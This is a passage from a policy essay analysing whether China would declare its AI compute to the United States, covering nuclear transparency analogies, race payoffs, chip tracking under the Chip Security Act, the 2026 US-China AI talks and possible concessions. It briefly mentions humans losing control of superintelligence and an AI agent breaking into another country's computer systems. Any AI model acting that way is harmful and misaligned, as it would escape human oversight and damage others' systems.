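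Outsiders know least about workloads. Baker and colleagues would monitor only the largest, which occupy thousands of chips for months, but to check rules on AI development a verifier must establish which models, data and code the developer used. Even a log without those details would help a rival. If a laboratory reports that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days, a rival knows that the run took at most 28.8 million chip-hours. Once the model is released, the rival can compare its abilities with the compute used to train it and judge how good the laboratory's methods are. Chinese developers have fewer chips, so they have particular reason to guard any technique that gets more out of each one.

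### Why chips are not warheads

The nuclear case for secrecy depends on the damage that a few surviving missiles could do, but a few surviving chips would hardly deter an attack. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, as estimates that include smuggled chips imply, a hidden site with 10,000 of them holds 0.5% of the total. If the rest were destroyed, the site's owner could do little more than train a modest model or serve some customers.

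The usefulness of compute depends on how much a country has. With about seven times China's compute, the United States could finish in one month a job that would occupy all of China's chips for seven months, if the work could be divided perfectly. Keeping Washington unsure whether China has 1.5 million or 2.5 million chips doesn't narrow that gap. It doesn't protect the chips either, because no plan to attack them depends on finding every one.

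*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that if the first ASI could disable other countries' nuclear deterrents, the state losing the race might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival could build it. The attacker would only need to destroy enough to remove the rival's lead, so it could succeed without a complete list of sites. The obvious target in this scenario is the United States. Disclosing locations would then endanger the stronger side, contrary to the doctrine that disclosure exposes the weak.

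Large data centres also can't be moved for protection, as China's mobile missiles can, because they depend on substations, cooling plants and fibre cables. Their location is mostly no longer secret once construction begins, whereas a missile launcher can leave a known base.

Information about chips also goes out of date faster than information about warheads, which stay in service for many years. The official Chinese total for AI computing grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, so the total a year earlier was only 36 per cent of the new one. A rival could still learn from the trend, and an address stays useful for as long as the building is in use. But China would risk less by declaring last year's computing total than by declaring its warheads.

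A strict treaty could make a few hidden chips valuable after all. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, one of which would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, a secret site with 10,000 H100s would exceed the training limit in about three days. If every other developer obeyed the ban, the site's owner could gain a real advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't confidently rule out a deliberately concealed site of that size, or one ten times larger. The nuclear logic therefore applies much more strongly when countries agree to hold or use very little compute than when they are free to buy as many chips as they can get.

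### What the leader stands to lose

If the United States and China made the same declarations about their chips and sites, China would probably reveal more new information. Epoch AI could name the owners of most of the world's AI chips, but it attributed many of China's only to the country as a whole. American firms also disclose a good deal to investors and local planning authorities. Coe and Vaynman observe that monitoring is more dangerous for a state that controls its press and conceals many of its affairs, because inspectors learn more that is new. During the Cold War, the United States thought its own openness put it at a disadvantage, so it asked for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted.

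The United States has more to lose from revealing workloads and methods. A rival that learns how an American laboratory trained its best model may be able to copy the method, but it can't copy chips by learning how many America has. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that a leading state may refuse even to work with a rival on safety, because the rival could use the results to catch up. It adds that some safety work touches on other secrets. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, for instance, involves sensitive knowledge about those weapons.

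American governments have made this calculation before. In the interwar negotiations, according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States expected to lose more than it gained from inspections, partly because Japan might discover how weak the defences of the Philippines were. In the 1980s it proposed inspections of Soviet missile plants "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same access to its own factories. Washington might likewise withdraw a proposal for full workload logs before Beijing had to refuse it.

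China's view that transparency favours the strong therefore fits the chip register in a declaration, because the United States can use export controls to act on what it learns. The view fits workloads poorly, unless Chinese laboratories have methods that American ones lack, which is possible because having more chips does not guarantee a lead in every technique.

### What a rival may read into silence

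Weak states sometimes want to reveal part of what they have. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a state has already revealed anything it would gain by revealing, so monitoring can only hurt it. China's behaviour roughly fits this. Its government publishes a national compute total, which shows progress because it is large and growing fast. It does not publish a breakdown by chip type, which would show how much of the total depends on foreign hardware.

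The assumption is too simple for compute, because different audiences can react differently to the same number. A high total might attract investors and impress other governments, but also prompt Congress to tighten export controls. A state may therefore publish a vague figure that satisfies investors and other governments without giving Congress much to use.

Rivals also draw conclusions from what a state doesn't disclose. If a state that usually advertises its successes stays silent, a rival may conclude that it has none, or equally that it has a secret programme. The state can't choose which of these its rival will believe. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him. His fear had some basis,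 since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

For compute, the two readings would lead Washington to different policies. If it thought China was hiding weakness, it would have more confidence in its export controls and less reason to offer anything for a declaration. If it suspected a secret programme, it might build faster. There is a limit to how large such a programme could be, because outsiders can see part of the world's chip supply. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts could trace all but about a million of the AI chips made so far, which puts a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. That bound will become less certain as more of China's chips come from its own factories, because outsiders will have to guess at a larger share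 of the supply. Wu made a similar argument about fissile material, which has a similar weakness.

### When information speeds up a race

The effect of a compute declaration depends largely on how a government in a race responds to news about its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes it could build ASI but sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It builds anyway, because it thinks that holding back would leave a 20 per cent chance of China building one, which it considers just as bad. On the same numbers, a declaration that persuaded Washington the chance of China building ASI was only 5 per cent would reverse the decision. Evidence that China had far more chips than expected would strengthen the case for building.

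In this example, a trailing state can calm the leader by proving that it trails. In the deterrence argument for opacity, by contrast, the stronger side has to worry about what it hasn't found. But reassuring the United States is useful to China only if China wants it to slow down, is willing to look weak for a while, and believes Washington wouldn't use the same evidence to justify holding China back for good.

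Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, and a verified declaration helps by raising *p*.

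The result depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and a declaration would make no difference. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of ASI make restraint very valuable to both governments. They also argue that competition draws effort away from keeping AI under control, citing *Racing to the Precipice*, a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A government that cared mainly about winning, or doubted that ASI was near, would assign different payoffs.

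Katzke and Futerman's analysis suggests that the leader has the strongest reason for opacity. They argue that a race to ASI risks war unless the rival doesn't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or believes that it can still win. If the United States published proof of an overwhelming lead, its rival might lose hope of winning and be more tempted to attack. A close race would avoid this, but it would make victory uncertain. Katzke and Futerman doubt that secrecy would solve the problem, because a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide.

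## How China has treated compute information and AI talks so far

No Chinese official or scholar appears to have publicly argued that transparency about AI compute favours the stronger side. Chinese authors have written a good deal about nuclear transparency and AI governance, but have not discussed compute declarations, chip registers or AI verification in those terms. The link is an inference, made mostly by foreign analysts. Beijing's conduct gives some indirect evidence, since the government already decides which compute figures to publish, has objected to American plans for tracking chips, and spent much of 2026 talking to Washington about AI.

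### The closest Chinese texts

Researchers outside China often link the transparency-security tradeoff to AI agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, lists it among the challenges of verifying such agreements, and Vaynman and Volpe expect it to obstruct arms control for AI.

Among Chinese scholars, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) come nearest to the subject in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They warn against copying nuclear controls for AI. In their view, people who do so stress what the technologies have in common and overlook how differently they work and affect the world. They also think the analogy's supporters treat China and the United States as a new pair of Cold War superpowers and leave out everyone else. A Chinese negotiator could use this argument against a chip register modelled on missile declarations,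 but it would equally weaken the case for nuclear-style secrecy about chips.

In a second article, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argue that the American armed forces' adoption of AI threatens strategic stability, partly because it makes armaments less transparent. This complaint fits the old Chinese demand that the strongest state disclose first, but is harder to reconcile with the claim that secrecy can be stabilising, unless that claim applies only to the weaker side. Ding and Jiang are writing about weapons, however, and they propose as remedies a stronger Chinese capability for AI-enabled warfare and a global framework of norms for military AI.

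Compute disclosure is also missing from *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a June 2026 report where it might have been expected. The report is by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. The report's five essays cover AI safety, wider cooperation, the Chinese and American paths to human-level AI, military uses and disinformation. In the English version, CISS gives priority to AI-enabled cyber incidents, which a government might mistake for deliberate escalation, and to the misuse of AI in biology.

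This silence is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. Some Chinese strategic writing is never published, and there is no public record of Washington asking China to declare its compute, so Chinese officials may have had no proposal to reject.

### What China publishes and withholds

The government publishes national totals, growth rates and targets for AI computing, and state media describe individual sites, sometimes giving their planned power or number of accelerator cards. It does not publish how many chips of each type Chinese companies hold, how many of them are foreign, or how much compute the armed forces use. China has also become more guarded about supercomputers. After 2021 it left at least two of its most powerful machines out of the international TOP500 ranking, even though Chinese researchers had published work done on one of them. By then the United States had put several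 Chinese supercomputing centres under export restrictions, and foreign specialists generally think China withheld the information to avoid more. If they are right, this is the closest thing to a precedent for AI compute, and China's concern was sanctions, not a military strike.

### The H20 dispute

China's sharpest reaction to chip tracking concerned the H20, a processor Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to let it resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk that the chip contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access, and to supply documents.

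To justify its suspicion, the regulator cited calls by members of Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but published no evidence of a backdoor when it announced the summons.

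Nvidia denied the charge, saying its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that building in such features would help hackers.

Beijing also had a commercial interest in the dispute. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about the H20 helped with that whether or not officials believed the security concerns. The regulator's complaint is therefore poor evidence of how much China fears disclosure itself.

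### Where the tracking proposals stand

The proposal that worried the regulator has since come close to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the US Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that it could detect their diversion to China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had approved attaching the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

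The Act leaves the method open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and "pings", in which a chip sends signals that show where it is. One way to locate a chip by ping is to time its replies to a server at a known location. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip moved to China would take too long to answer, or would not answer at all.

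The Commerce Department would choose among these methods under the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, and any one would be enough. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the inspections need only be "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move chips beforehand. The committee's text also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

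Accounts differ on whether tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips. According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits.

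This announcement makes the Chinese regulator's worry about tracking look more justified than it did in July 2025. Nvidia had denied that anyone could secretly access or control the H20, and software that a customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor, so the announcement does not show that the denial was false.

Beijing has opposed the legislation as part of a wider complaint about export controls. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its reaction in July, when senators moved to add the legislation and two other measures aimed at China to the defence bill. The other two would restrict sales of chips and of the machines that make them.

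### Why tracking differs from a declaration

A government could reject American chip tracking and still accept mutual declarations. Under the Chip Security Act, American companies would gather information about chips that foreigners had bought, and American officials would use it against smugglers. China would have no access to the data and would learn nothing about chips in the United States. In a mutual declaration, Chinese officials would decide how to collect the Chinese figures, compile them, and receive American figures in return. They would not need to run foreign software on any chip.

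A declaration would also cover chips made by Huawei, whereas the Act applies only to chips that come under American export rules. Beijing might find a declaration less offensive than the Act's method but think it reveals more.

The regulator's complaint about hidden functions would come up again if an agreement relied on chips to report on themselves. Chinese officials would want to know who wrote the code, and Americans would want to know the same about a Huawei chip. A written declaration would avoid that dispute, but someone would still have to check it.

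China's objection to export controls is hard to separate from the question of declaring compute, because a chip register would help Washington enforce those controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American plans to govern AI through compute developed alongside the October 2022 export controls, which aimed to slow China's progress. A Chinese official who accepts this account could easily see an international chip register as the next stage of the same policy, even if the people proposing it care only about safety.

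American policy in November 2026 gave China another reason to be careful. On 16 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would end up in China. The rule also aims to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in foreign data centres. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry the next day called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning enforcing American law outside the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

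Both ministries objected to losing access to chips, and neither complained about having to reveal anything. But the rule makes it riskier for China to declare all the compute its companies use, because Washington would learn which foreign data centres were still serving them. A declaration limited to chips on Chinese territory would not carry that risk.

### Sovereignty, access and the United Nations

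Beijing's general statements on AI governance contain arguments it could use for or against declaring compute. The November 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office has a chapter on security in "emerging fields", meaning outer space, cyberspace and AI. The office wants the UN to be central to writing rules for these fields, with every country taking part and developing countries having a stronger voice. It says that "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by blocs of countries cannot replace universal ones, let alone justify sanctions. Beijing would immediately raise this objection to a compute agreement that Washington drafted with its allies and then offered to China.

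The passage on cyberspace is more relevant to data centres. In it, the government claims jurisdiction over information and communications infrastructure, resources and data within China's territory, and a right to protect important data from theft and interference. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre would therefore need China's consent. Inspectors need the host's consent in any country, and China has admitted them under treaties. According to the white paper, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member state, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. In the same chapter as the cyberspace passage, which covers emerging fields, the government also describes registering its space objects as openness. So China does not object to registers on principle, although a list of satellites reveals much less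 than a list of chips because other countries can track satellites anyway.

The white paper also connects arms control to access to technology. The government opposes the abuse of export controls, and accuses a handful of countries of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, reads these passages partly as a thinly veiled attack on American efforts to keep China away from the most advanced AI. A state that holds this view can answer a request for compute figures by asking whether the restrictions will end.

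In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. In the plan, China calls for more data centres and computing capacity, especially for developing countries, and for common standards for computing power. It does not ask states to declare their computing capacity, but a common standard would make China's published totals easier to compare with foreign estimates.

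Chinese leaders have become more explicit about the dangers of AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. A later edition, also from 2026, adds a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping warned that people could lose control of AI. Xi called for laws, "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collected the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. The quotations show that Chinese leaders take the subject seriously, but Xi did not say who would do the monitoring, and he may have meant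 only that China should closely supervise its own companies.

### From Beijing to Washington

China and the United States had held official talks on AI only once before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, whereas the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

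Later in 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries held no further official talks on AI for the next two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the intergovernmental dialogue on 19 May but gave few details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By July, expectations for the first meeting were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China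 reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Trade negotiators also handled the AI discussions in September. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for economic talks, and China Daily reported that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Washington had reportedly planned to raise cyberattacks directed by AI. The Chinese were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint. Washington is usually the side asking for reassurance in nuclear talks, where Beijing declines to give figures, but on AI China was asking too, as the weaker side, about rules and conduct rather than quantities.

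After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and that it would meet again by November. They had also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the announcement did not specify what kind of incident would qualify or what each side would have to report.

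An incident channel is a modest form of transparency. Triolo told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the news on. The government giving the warning would have to disclose what the agent had done and whether anyone had stopped it, but not how many chips the company owned. Even so, Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

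### What the November round produced

In a speech on 10 November about the next meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He did not mention counting or declaring compute. Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres.

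Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the article, the two governments agreed in principle to explore an incident-notification mechanism, but its scope and operation were still unclear. This is a weaker commitment than the one the White House announced in September.

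The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. This was the main new result, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is a promise about conduct, close to the transparency of intentions that China has always preferred, and it requires neither side to reveal what it has.

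### Was compute on the agenda?

None of the public accounts of these talks mentions compute declarations, chip registers or the verification of AI development. Chips came up constantly around the talks, but as goods that one side wanted to buy and the other wanted to withhold. Before the May summit, researchers at Fudan University said people in China were watching closely for any signal on export controls, including whether Nvidia's chief executive would join Trump's delegation. After Shenzhen, Bessent was still discussing which Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. The governments may have discussed compute in private, but if so, they have announced no result.

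Some Chinese experts would like to keep AI talks separate from disputes such as the one over American chip exports. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at CISS, said in May that discussing such issues in other meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. He suggested that the AI dialogue could cover topics such as how AI affects jobs for young people. His advice addresses a common American suspicion, held by critics described in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, that Beijing will use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not support that suspicion, since Beijing could easily have complained there about a rule that was three days old but chose to do so elsewhere.

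Separating chips from safety is a problem for anyone who wants a compute declaration, because a declaration concerns both. A safety dialogue that leaves out chips can't cover a register of them, and if trade negotiators took up the register, they would bargain over it along with tariffs and export licences.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the talks' September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reports. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in the talks as a way for each government to understand the risks and build confidence.

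The November meeting somewhat supports his estimate, since it added only an unwritten understanding. But two months is a short time to judge a new channel, and the governments had barely begun the administrative work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through on decisions, the presidents' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". Sun made a similar point after Shenzhen, saying the test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. A compute declaration would need far more administrative work than a hotline does, because officials would have to define a chip, a site and an owner before either side could report a number.

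## What China could ask for, and how to limit what it reveals

In the past, China has usually received something in return for being more transparent, such as technology, international standing or less tension on a border. It would also want something in return for declaring its compute to the United States, and how much it asked for would depend on how much the information could hurt it. Washington could offer a concession that meets China's demand, or ask for less revealing data so that China demands less.

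### The bargain in numbers

China should accept if what it gains is worth at least as much as the harm it suffers:

g + c ≥ (1 − m)e

Here e is the harm to China from full exposure, and m is the share of that harm that a careful design prevents. China gains g from seeing the American declaration, and c is the value to China of any further concession. The United States should accept if what it learns is worth more to it than what it concedes.

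Suppose that e is 10, g is 3 and the design removes none of the exposure, so m is 0. China then needs a concession worth at least 7. If the information is worth 5 to Washington and Washington loses 1 for each unit of c, it will concede less than 5, and there is no deal. Now suppose a better design removes 60 per cent of the exposure. China's remaining loss is 4, so with g still 3 it needs a concession worth only 1. Even if the less detailed information is worth only 4 to Washington, both sides will accept any concession worth at least 1 and less than 4.

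The better design works because it reduces the concession China would need by 6 but the value of the information by only 1. If that value falls steadily from 5 to 4 as m rises from 0 to 0.6, a deal becomes possible once m exceeds 0.24. Above 0.7, China would need no concession.

How much Washington loses by making a concession matters as much as the concession's size. If it lost only 0.5 for each unit of c, it could offer China almost 10 in return for information worth 5, and the deal would work with no protection. The best concessions are therefore those that Beijing values highly and that Washington loses little by making. In practice g may be small, because American companies already publish much about their data centres.

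### What the numbers leave out

China may doubt that Washington will deliver what it promises. If China thinks the chance of delivery is one in five, a concession that would be worth 5 if delivered is worth 1 to China as a promise.

| Case | Least China will accept | Washington will pay less than | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection for the data | 7 | 5 | No |
| Design removes 60 per cent of the exposure | 1 | 4 | Yes |
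| The same design, but China gives the promise a one in five chance | 5 | 4 | No |

Washington also has doubts, because China might leave chips off the list. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that the declaration is worthless, information that would be worth 4 if reliable is worth only 2. Inspections would restore some of that value but also reveal more about China, the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman modelled.

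The formula also treats each government as a single actor. Chinese internet companies want American chips, while officials in Beijing want those companies to buy Chinese ones. American agencies disagree as well. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced the November rule on foreign data centres, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this unusual wording suggests that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

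China can also offer minerals instead of data in exchange for relief from export controls. It can withhold minerals again later, which it can't do with information it has already shared. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The same article reports that China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November.

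### American chips as payment

Relief from chip export controls seems the obvious concession for China to request, but its value is uncertain because Washington keeps changing the rules, as it did twice in 2025 for Nvidia's H20. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

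Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for shipping H200 chips to China and Macau. Shipments can't exceed half the quantity American customers receive for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, buyers must follow export compliance procedures, and the United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on eligible H200s passing through the country. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

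By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these approvals roughly match everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

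Actual sales were much smaller. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, but the H20 had earned only about $50 million in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, including licensed ones. It gave no reason, but its chief executive had resigned the week before in a scandal involving allegations of Chinese espionage.

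Beijing has also held back purchases. It allowed the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed sources who say that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000, and total approvals may be fewer than 200,000.

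The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, but an eight-chip H200 server sells for about $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market, or about $112,500 per chip. Nvidia may not have recorded most of those chips as sales to China, or the stockpile may be smaller than the sources believe.

### Do Chinese chips make relief less valuable?

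More H200 licences would be worth little to the Chinese government, which is turning away most of the chips that Washington has already approved. Chinese companies clearly value the chips more. CNA reports that the unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in a year, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that the controls permit. But the government would negotiate, not the companies, so its valuation determines c.

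James argues that the H200 arrived too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. But Beijing was steering customers towards those chips, so their market share is weaker evidence of their quality than it seems. In late 2025 regulators considered allowing H200 imports only for companies that also bought Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A year later Chinese chips still lacked some of the H200's capabilities. A memory shortage also limits how many chips Huawei can make, so imports would add a great deal of compute for years.

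Chinese chips lower the value of relief from export controls mainly because Beijing wants them to succeed. It fears depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and events since April 2025 have given it good reason. A binding commitment to supply chips for several years might be worth more to Beijing than a larger quota that could be withdrawn after the next scandal. The Blackwell would be more valuable to China than the H200, but the Trump administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell it there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

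### Concessions other than chips

Access to chipmaking equipment or high-bandwidth memory would suit Beijing better because it would help China make its own chips, but for the same reason it would be a bigger concession for Washington. The United States can stop selling chips if relations worsen, but a lithography machine it has already allowed into China would keep working, at least until it needed parts or service. American policy is also getting stricter. The November rule narrowed the ways foundries and packaging firms can show that a chip for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

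Letting Chinese companies rent compute abroad may be a more promising concession. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

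Washington could exempt foreign data centres whose Chinese customers declared the compute they used. The United States would give up relatively little, because the chips would stay outside China and a host country could switch them off if the deal failed. Beijing would value the concession less because Washington could easily withdraw it. Washington would also be making a concession for information it may soon get anyway, because BIS expects exporters to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners.

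Another possibility is to share AI models instead of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a leading developer could place a model on secure chips in a rival country. The rival could use the model privately and the developer could not withdraw it, but the rival could not copy it or remove its safeguards. China would get some benefit from American compute without getting the compute itself, but this requires hardware that does not yet exist.

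A promise not to use declared data for sanctions looks easy to make and addresses China's main worry about a chip register, but Congress might still publish the data. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licence data that American companies had given the Commerce Department, naming Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) calls the release unusual and reports that the committee's chairman used powers under the Export Control Reform Act. After that release, a president's promise to protect Chinese data would not reassure Beijing much. A law or treaty would be firmer, but Congress would have to approve it.

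The promise might also require American officials to ignore evidence of smuggling. An amnesty limited to chips already in China on the day of the declaration would be easier to defend, because officials could still punish later smuggling. But it would reward companies that had broken the rules.

China could instead ask the United States to limit its larger compute holdings, which would fit China's old demand that the strongest power cut first. Washington would give up a great deal by accepting a cap on total American compute. A temporary limit on the size of training runs might be easier to accept, because neither country would have to give up chips. It would constrain the United States more than China, since American developers are better able to exceed it, but both governments might want such a limit if they feared losing control of more powerful systems.

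### The American case against paying with chips

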